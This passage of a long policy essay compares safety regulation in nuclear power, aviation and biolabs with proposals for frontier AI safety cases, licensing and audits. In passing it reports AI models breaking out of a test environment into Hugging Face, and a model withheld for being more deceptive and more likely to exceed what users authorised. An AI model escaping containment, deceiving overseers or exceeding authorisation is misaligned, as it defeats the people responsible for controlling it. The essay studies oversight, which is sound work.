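Engineers call the result "paper safety". Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method, blames the format, because someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to try to show that it is dangerous. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. Whatever the document is called, an independent reviewer has to try to prove it wrong, and the Nimrod's safety case had no such reviewer until after the crash.

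### The American overhaul

The Nimrod inquiry exposed a review that was too easy, whereas critics of American nuclear licensing complain that the process is too slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which favours new reactor designs, reported that the NRC estimated three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven for the two-step route, even for good applications. The Alliance expected the newer designs to be simpler and safer, and argued that they needed reviews of one to three years to attract investors and customers.

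President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He noted that the US authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two authorised since had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost, and pointed out that other energy sources carry risks too, such as air pollution. Sunstein made the same general point about precautions.

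The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It also required:

- a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, and on keeping an existing one running within 12
- caps on the hourly fees that the NRC charges applicants, so that it loses money if it is late
- staff cuts, although the teams that license new reactors could grow
- a smaller Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which would concentrate on new or notable issues
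- attention to the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security, as well as to safety

The NRC normally makes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years to finish each. By May 2026 it was working on 33 at once, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that the agency was rushing, saying that much of the technical work had been under way for more than a decade, but he conceded that some rules would miss the deadline.

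Part 53, the NRC's optional licensing route that became final in March 2026, moves American practice some way towards the safety case. Under the older rules, a probabilistic risk assessment mostly supplements detailed requirements, but it is central to Part 53 (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, then must demonstrate that the design protects the public. This suits reactors unlike those the older rules were written for. It also demands more of the NRC's reviewers, who must judge an unfamiliar argument as well as check a design against a list.

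In July the agency proposed a further 553 pages of changes. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that one of them would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". A separate proposal would drop the rule that operators must keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, and rely on fixed limits instead. Focusing on credible risks could save a lot of pointless work, but the effect depends on who decides which risks are credible. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi, for example, prepared for a much smaller tsunami than the one that hit the plant.

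Other changes reduce the number of people who can challenge an application, or the time they have to do it. An October rule lets applicants reuse data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that classified data could escape civilian scrutiny, and that the NRC promised to keep its reviews independent. In November the agency set strict deadlines for contested hearings. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it dropped two tougher proposals, one of which would have limited opponents' right to appear without a lawyer.

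The advisory committee will also lose some of its work under a rule described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It will no longer review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and it will lose the power to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The NRC expects it to save only about $390,000 a year, so the case for it has to rest on speed.

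The agency has meanwhile lost many of its reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power* that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A 2024 law gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 it had used these powers only to give bonuses to 18 people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them.

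Supporters reply that the reviews have become faster anyway. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) reports that the agency approved a construction permit for a new type of small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. It adds that most of the people the auditors interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety.

A quick approval is evidence that a review was efficient, but not that it was sound. The accident record won't show soon whether reviews are sound, because the American reactor fleet would have to run for more than 300 years without an accident to confirm that it meets the NRC's limit on core damage. Counting the serious faults that reviewers still find in applications would probably be more useful. The government can reasonably accept a little more risk from reactors in exchange for cheaper and cleaner power, but not from a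 technology whose first accident might kill most people.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

No government has a detailed rulebook for frontier AI comparable to the NRC's, so the safety case has attracted a lot of interest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their policies, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote templates for them.

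The simplest template is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model is safe to release because it cannot, for instance, carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence is a set of tests that the model fails. This argument no longer works once a model passes the tests, and OpenAI could hardly have used it for the models that broke into Hugging Face. The developer must then argue that its safeguards would hold against a capable model, which is much harder to show.

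Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the case when they begin to design a system and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written cases for a model's release, based on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during testing, when its safety comes from decisions engineers made throughout its design.

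They also find gaps in the arguments. One published framework gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but does not explain why that evidence is enough. Another counts only harms that reach thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. If a developer gives a model a badly chosen goal and the model does minor damage, that framework might ignore the fault, which could later cause a disaster.

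Feakins and colleagues propose that developers work through each hazard from the start of training. For example, a model might learn dangerous facts about weapons because the developer cannot remove them all from the training data. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get round this, so the developer adds further training and filters, and records the risk that remains. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

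This advice is sensible, but the last step is troubling. On an oil platform, most of the remaining risk falls on people who work there and know about it, whereas an AI company would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone. Feakins and colleagues recommend the British rule of reducing risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. They also note that the harm from an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. If so, no safety measure would ever cost too much, and a developer could not use the rule to decide when to stop reducing risk. Someone would still have to set a limit on the probability of such a catastrophe.

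Some critics would abandon safety cases. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, worries that they distort people's thinking and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. The Nimrod inquiry gives some support to that worry.

OpenAI has begun to address the complaint about timing. In September 2026, it called for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make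 training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines did not cover a model's release or its use inside the company. In November, OpenAI adopted safety cases as part of its wider safety programme, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September plan would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if the company fully carried it out. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes withhold its own product. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. But the company gave up fairly little by cancelling, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the same base model could be reused.

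OpenAI's reviewers are still its own managers. In November the company announced that assessors from four outside organisations would work inside it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The assessors may well find problems that the managers missed, but unlike the Health and Safety Executive, they cannot reject a safety case.

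### Should governments license AI?

An official licensing body would have the power to refuse approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier AI, and recommends several steps to take first. Proposals for such a body usually use the FDA and the FAA as models.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, examined the first of these models with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought that a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, many of the possible harms are too uncertain to be given probabilities, the harms might spread beyond the product's users, and several companies may share the work of building and running one system. They still left room for approval, suggesting that governments could overcome some of these difficulties by learning from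 other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that general-purpose AI creates too many kinds of risk for a single body to handle. He also fears that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the body, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over such an important technology. Instead, he proposes requiring companies to be open about the most serious risks, funding government experts to test models for threats to national security, and building up a network of private organisations to verify companies' claims.

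The objection about scope is the easier one to answer, because a licensing body would not need to assess every use of a model. A drug company asks for approval to treat a particular disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no particular use for a regulator to assess. But the body could ask only whether a model might escape its developer's control, or help someone to make a biological weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack. It could leave biased decisions and bad medical advice to other agencies.

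Ball's worry about power is harder to dismiss, and the NRC's recent history supports it. One executive order changed the agency's priorities, its staffing and nearly all its rules. A president could do the same to an AI regulator to help favoured companies or hold back others. But power is also concentrated without licensing, because a few executives now decide whether to release each model.

A licensing body would also face two practical problems. An 18-month deadline is fast for a reactor, but developers would release many generations of AI models in that time. Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A two-step licence, like the old one for reactors, could be part of the answer. A developer would need one permit to train a model above a certain size and another to release it. The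 regulator could also approve the containment and monitoring systems once for a whole series of models, much as the NRC certifies a standard reactor design.

Private verifiers could work faster than a government agency, but they depend on the companies that let them in. Ball gives Apollo Research as an early example of such a verifier, and it is now one of the four assessors inside OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before having a serious conversation.

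## Inspectors, peer review and accident reporting

A licence or safety case describes a machine at one moment. Parts then wear out, staff leave and managers look for savings, so someone has to keep checking that the safeguards still work. The people best able to do this usually work for the companies that run the machines, or hope to work for them. Regulators have spent decades trying to use these experts' knowledge without letting companies excuse their own mistakes.

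### Regulators and promoters

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its attempt to hide poor test results showed how badly those two jobs could conflict. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without alleging any of these, which suggests the law protects commissioners less than its wording implies.

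Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee, can happen without bribery. In Japan, the utilities knew more than the officials did, and retired officials often took jobs in the industry. When a government safety commission considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, it asked the utilities to draft the reasons why plants didn't need to. Regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima site could cut off its power, but they did not make the owner act. Japan has since set up a new regulator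 outside the ministry and restricted its staff from moving back to agencies that promote nuclear power.

Separation helps, but a separate regulator can still give way to a company. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, were cracking. They drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

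The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, had already accused the NRC of declaring problems solved before plants had fixed them. Its report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority improvements that were still missing at 62 or more plants. One concerned the emergency sump, which collects leaked water so that pumps can return it to the core. The NRC had declared that issue resolved eleven years earlier, but it had come back four times. The sump warning held up well, as NRC analysts who later assessed Davis-Besse found that debris might have clogged its sump.

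### Inspectors on site

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and respond at once if something goes wrong. Specialists in subjects such as fire and security visit from other offices.

Inspectors give each problem a colour according to how much it raised the chance of core damage. Green means the chance rose by less than 1 in a million, and red means it rose by at least 1 in 10,000. The NRC uses these findings and data the plant reports every quarter to put each reactor in one of five categories. A reactor in a worse category gets more inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down.

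The NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in its best category for 2025 and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Ratings this high could mean that the plants are very safe or that the inspectors are lenient. The NRC normally checks each year whether the inspection programme is working. But its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* says the agency suspended parts of this self-assessment for 2024 and 2025 because a new law had given its staff other urgent work.

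### Three Mile Island and peer review

Davis-Besse had also provided the clearest warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there opened and closed repeatedly, then stuck open. Operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at low power, and after about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and blocked the leak. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both plants, urged the company to warn its other customers. The warning had not reached Three Mile Island when a valve stuck open there 18 months later and its operators made the same mistake.

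The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. They had a selfish reason to cooperate, since another accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

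INPO now has about 375 staff, many of them on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The utilities expected to lend it another 650 people for short visits in 2025. A typical review of a plant works like this:

1. INPO staff study the plant's records, such as its equipment failures, and decide what to examine closely.
2. A team of INPO staff and experts from other plants spends about two weeks on site. They watch people do their normal work and observe how operators handle emergencies in a simulator.
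3. The team compares what it saw with the industry's standards, which cover 15 areas of performance and often go beyond the law. It checks the facts with the plant's own staff.
4. The team briefs the utility's chief executive, including on the plant's safety culture, meaning how far its managers and workers put safety first.
5. INPO sends a confidential report with a list of problems and an overall numerical grade. It later checks whether the plant has fixed the problems.

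A visitor who runs maintenance at another plant can recognise a shortcut that a government inspector might overlook. The visitor also takes any good ideas back to their own plant.

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. Its grades matter partly because chief executives learn at a private annual conference how they compare with their peers. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO also shares its reports with the industry's insurer. It keeps the grades from the public, which probably makes plant staff more candid but stops outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict enough. INPO's reviewers visited Davis-Besse while the hole in the lid was growing and also missed it.

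The best evidence that peer pressure needs a regulator behind it comes from the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

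### An INPO for AI

The political scientist David Victor, who sits on the independent advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), argued for an AI counterpart in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He thinks INPO succeeded by concentrating on learning about new risks rather than on punishing companies that break rules. Reviewers who do not understand the technology can be worse than none, and the industry employs most of the experts. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so a small group of American firms could start the organization and others could join later.

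Victor expects AI companies to be reluctant to lend out their best engineers or to expose trade secrets. He suggests paying independent engineers well enough to do the reviews full-time. He also criticises the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators in companies, arguing that the evaluators would not be independent enough.

Victor himself pointed out the plan's greatest weakness. In the KPBS radio interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said that almost every successful case of self-regulation happened because a government was ready to step in. He thought the US government was signalling that it did not want to regulate AI. He hoped that fear of lawsuits and losing public trust might motivate companies instead, but some were clearly keener than others. At Peach Bottom, a utility with much to lose from an accident still ignored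 its peers until the NRC acted.

AI companies compete with one another, whereas American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. Three Mile Island also frightened the whole nuclear industry without killing anyone, and an AI industry that waits for a similar shock might get one it could not survive. Victor also notes that INPO reviews how people operate a known technology, while many of the dangers of AI come from inventing new systems. For those dangers, he would look to other precedents, such as genetic engineering.

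### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf because it cannot afford enough specialists of its own. It initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push up its nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, so one faulty reading could activate it. Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. After test flights in 2016, it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out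 of the pilots' manual.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moved the tail. The crew's report after landing left out much of what happened, and mechanics did not find the fault. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS activated again on the same plane. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

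That December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

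MCAS now compares two sensors and, each time they show that the nose is too high, activates only once. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about changes to critical systems and requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it. The law also penalises managers who pressure those employees. In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and the FAA then limited how many MAXs Boeing could build. In September 2025, it allowed Boeing to issue some certificates again, with Boeing and government inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

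The FAA has kept delegation but checks it more closely. This is defensible because Boeing's engineers understand their aircraft best. But, as the FAA learned only after two crashes, someone at the regulator must know enough to notice when a minor feature has become dangerous.

### Reporting without punishment

The Lion Air crew's incomplete report led to deaths, as a similar failure to share information had in 1974. On 1 December that year, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

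The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. The following year NASA took over the scheme as a neutral party. A pilot, controller or mechanic can now send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System a confidential account of a mistake or hazard. Analysts may phone for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person, add the account to a public database and alert the FAA to urgent dangers.

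The FAA does not fine people or suspend their licences over a mistake that they report to NASA within ten days, provided it was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports. The reports are useful for finding unexpected hazards but cannot show how common each one is, because reporting is voluntary.

Accident investigators follow the same principle. Congress fully separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1974, because its investigators sometimes have to criticise the FAA, which is part of that department. The board can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone or write rules. The FAA can reject the board's recommendations but has to explain why. Nobody can use the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident in a lawsuit for damages. According to its *2025 Annual Report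 to Congress*, the NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports that year and issued 131 safety recommendations, 14 of them urgent.

Both systems give up some punishment in return for information. This is worthwhile for honest mistakes, which people will otherwise hide. It is less useful against someone who means to cause harm, since such a person is unlikely to file a report.

### Measuring near misses

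The NRC goes further and calculates how close each event at a reactor came to disaster. Two inquiries led to this programme. In 1978 the Lewis Committee recommended analysing small failures that might lead to a major accident, and after Three Mile Island an NRC inquiry called for a systematic study of operating experience.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the agency assesses failures at nuclear plants. Plants must report significant failures, and analysts set aside events that clearly posed little risk. For each remaining event, they use the plant's computer model for estimating core damage frequency. They mark the equipment that failed as failed and calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. If that chance was at least one in a million, they usually call the event a precursor. If it was at least one in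 a thousand, they call it a significant precursor.

On 10 August 2020, a violent windstorm cut the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa off from the grid. The reactor shut down automatically, and its two emergency diesel generators supplied electricity. About ten hours later, storm debris began to clog the filters for the generators' cooling water. Operators bypassed one filter, and both generators kept running until grid power returned the next day.

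In the NRC's final analysis, the probability that the accident would have led to core damage was 8 in 10,000. On the most likely path, which accounted for about 35 per cent of that risk, both generators would have failed, two backup pumps that run on the reactor's steam would also have failed, and operators would not have restored power within 30 minutes. The storm carried as much risk as eight years of operation at the NRC's limit on core damage.

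The chance would have been about ten times higher, or 1 in 125, without the portable pumps and generators that the NRC (2021) takes into account in its review of the storm. After Fukushima, the agency had ordered plants to prepare such equipment. The equipment's benefit in Iowa is good evidence that one country can learn from another's accident.

The result depends on judgement as well as data. The preliminary estimate presented at the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* was 1 in 1,000, which would have made the storm a significant precursor. Other events came much closer to disaster:

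| Event | What happened | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | A fire burned the cables of several safety systems | 4 in 10 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Faulty instruments misled operators, and cooling equipment boiled dry | 3 in 10 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | 1 in 1,000 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Acid ate through the reactor lid, and other safeguards had faults | 6 in 1,000 |
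| Duane Arnold, 2020 | A storm cut off grid power for about a day | 8 in 10,000 |

Adding up such probabilities gives a rough estimate of how many accidents to expect. The significant precursors from October 1973 until Three Mile Island add up to about 0.9 accidents, and one happened. Those from 1980 to 2024 add up to only about 0.06. This drop is better evidence than the absence of another meltdown that American reactors have become safer, because it uses dozens of events instead of one. It is still not proof, because two events account for more than three-quarters of the first total and all the figures depend on the same models that analysts use to predict accidents.

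The ranking can also mislead. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 scored only 1 in 1,000, but the same sequence destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Regulators should therefore study how each event unfolded as well as its score.

The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65 per cent of the combined risk. But 16 precursors in the last three years involved failed emergency generators, matching the record for a three-year period. Plants can fix such a weakness before it contributes to an accident.

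Precursor analysis is probably the best substitute for learning from disasters, because it draws lessons from events in which nobody was hurt. But to use it, analysts must already know the main paths from a small failure to a catastrophe. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, nobody had a risk model of those paths for working out how much worse the incident could have become.

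### When near misses seem normal

After a near miss, in which a safeguard fails but nothing terrible follows, people may decide that they did not need the safeguard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts.

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. In 1981, engineers found that gas had partly burned a ring during a launch. The shuttle had returned safely, so they judged the damage acceptable. When they later found more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. On one flight the gas burned a third of the way through a ring, and some officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official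 inquiry, objected that a ring designed not to burn at all had no safety margin once it did. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings, but their managers overruled them.

This could happen without anyone being reckless, because each decision was only slightly worse than the last and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Much the same thing happened in the crowded airspace around Reagan National Airport in Washington, where an army helicopter and an airliner collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed earlier records and found that, in just over three years, helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. In 85 cases they were far closer. The FAA had the data but had not recognised the pattern.

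One remedy is to decide, before anyone has a launch date to meet, what result would stop the activity. Another is to judge each event by how many safeguards were left, as the NRC does, instead of by whether it ended well. An AI developer might similarly treat a model's escape from a test environment as serious even if the model did nothing harmful outside it.

### Auditing frontier AI

AI companies let in outside testers mostly on terms that the companies negotiate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a financial audit, in which independent experts see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good practice.

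The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors take on trust.

| Level | Length of audit | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system through its normal interface, some internal documents and interviews with key staff | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, training records, safety cases and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample and sophisticated fraud |
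| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data, records of computing use and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading AI company, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

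Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. A company might have a well-protected public product and a more dangerous model that only its staff use. It might also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit. Boeing's changes to MCAS caused a similar problem, because FAA engineers were relying on an outdated description. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and continuous monitoring to detect those changes.

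They admitted that the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if companies and governments soon invested heavily. Both levels require a reliable way to show what a company has used its computers for, so that it cannot hide a large training run. Auditors would also need to examine models without being able to steal them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried a secure system for this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

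Qualified auditors are also scarce, and training more of them quickly could lower standards. Companies normally choose and pay their auditors, who might then hesitate to offend a customer. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and an official body, like the one that oversees American accounting firms, to accredit auditors and punish bad ones. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

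The two levels that seemed achievable soonest would help against carelessness, which contributed to most of the accidents in this section. But they depend on the company not actively deceiving its auditors. Relying on that is risky when companies have so much to gain from being first, and it would be unacceptable between rival countries. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues expect governments would have to take part, because private auditors could not enforce such an agreement or see all the secret information it covered.

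## Reviewing dangerous biological research

Inspectors and accident investigators find faults in machines that are already running. That may be too late for a dangerous pathogen, because an escaped virus can spread to other countries before anyone knows it is out. Governments therefore try to make some experiments safer, or stop them, before they begin. Wolinetz (2024), a former official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the Senate that American rules cover both biosafety, which means protecting people from pathogens, and biosecurity, which means keeping pathogens away from people who might misuse them.

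### Containment and the Pirbright leak

Laboratories use four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical agent | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary benches, gloves and hand-washing |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that might splash or create a mist |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of doors, and air that flows inwards |
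| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust air and sterilised waste |

The American manual on biosafety levels is advisory, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), though funders often require laboratories to follow it. It recommends equipment and procedures but sets no maximum probability that a pathogen will escape, so a laboratory can follow it fully without anyone knowing how often to expect a leak.

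One of the best-documented leaks happened at Pirbright in Surrey, England, where a publicly funded animal health institute shared a site with Merial, a vaccine company. Both worked with the foot-and-mouth disease virus, which is almost harmless to people but spreads very fast among cattle, sheep and pigs. The site had Britain's highest level of containment for animal diseases. On 3 August 2007, vets confirmed the disease on a farm a few miles away, and the strain matched one from 1967 that both laboratories used.

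Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through the drains. Merial grew it in large volumes and treated the waste with chemicals, but some virus could survive until the waste reached a second treatment plant elsewhere on the site. The pipes leading there were old and cracked. Heavy rain in July probably washed virus into the surrounding soil, and lorries from a building project then carried mud out along a road that passed the first infected farm. The institute and Merial had known for some time that the pipes needed work but had not agreed on who should pay.

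The air filters, showers and double doors made no difference because the weak point was a pipe outside the buildings. Oversight was also weak, since the government department that licensed and inspected the site was one of the institute's main customers. The virus reached eight farms before officials stopped it by banning the movement of livestock and killing herds, a measure they could not have used against a human disease.

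Other leaks have killed people. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how anthrax accidentally released from a Soviet military plant in 1979 killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and how officials blamed bad meat. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS in their laboratory and started an outbreak of nine cases, one of them fatal. An influenza pandemic in 1977 may also have begun in a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

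### Committees and lists

In the United States, researchers' own colleagues are usually the first to review an experiment. NIH introduced guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, a year after scientists debated its dangers at the Asilomar conference in California. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The committee decides which biosafety level a project needs and checks that the laboratory and its staff are ready.

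Committees must publish the minutes of any meeting held since June 2025. Institutions have 30 days to report a significant accident to NIH, but must report immediately if someone in a biosafety level 3 or 4 lab may have been exposed to a pathogen.

These guidelines cover only genetically modified material, so a laboratory can work with a natural pathogen without this review. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) proposes extending the system to toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease. NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also promises less administrative burden for low-risk work.

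A separate system controls who may hold the most dangerous agents. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five, Congress required laboratories to register before holding any of the pathogens and toxins on an official list of "select agents". The government checks the background of everyone with access. Unlike most other American controls, the law applies to private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. But background checks are least useful against trusted insiders, and the FBI concluded that an army scientist who worked with anthrax had sent the letters.

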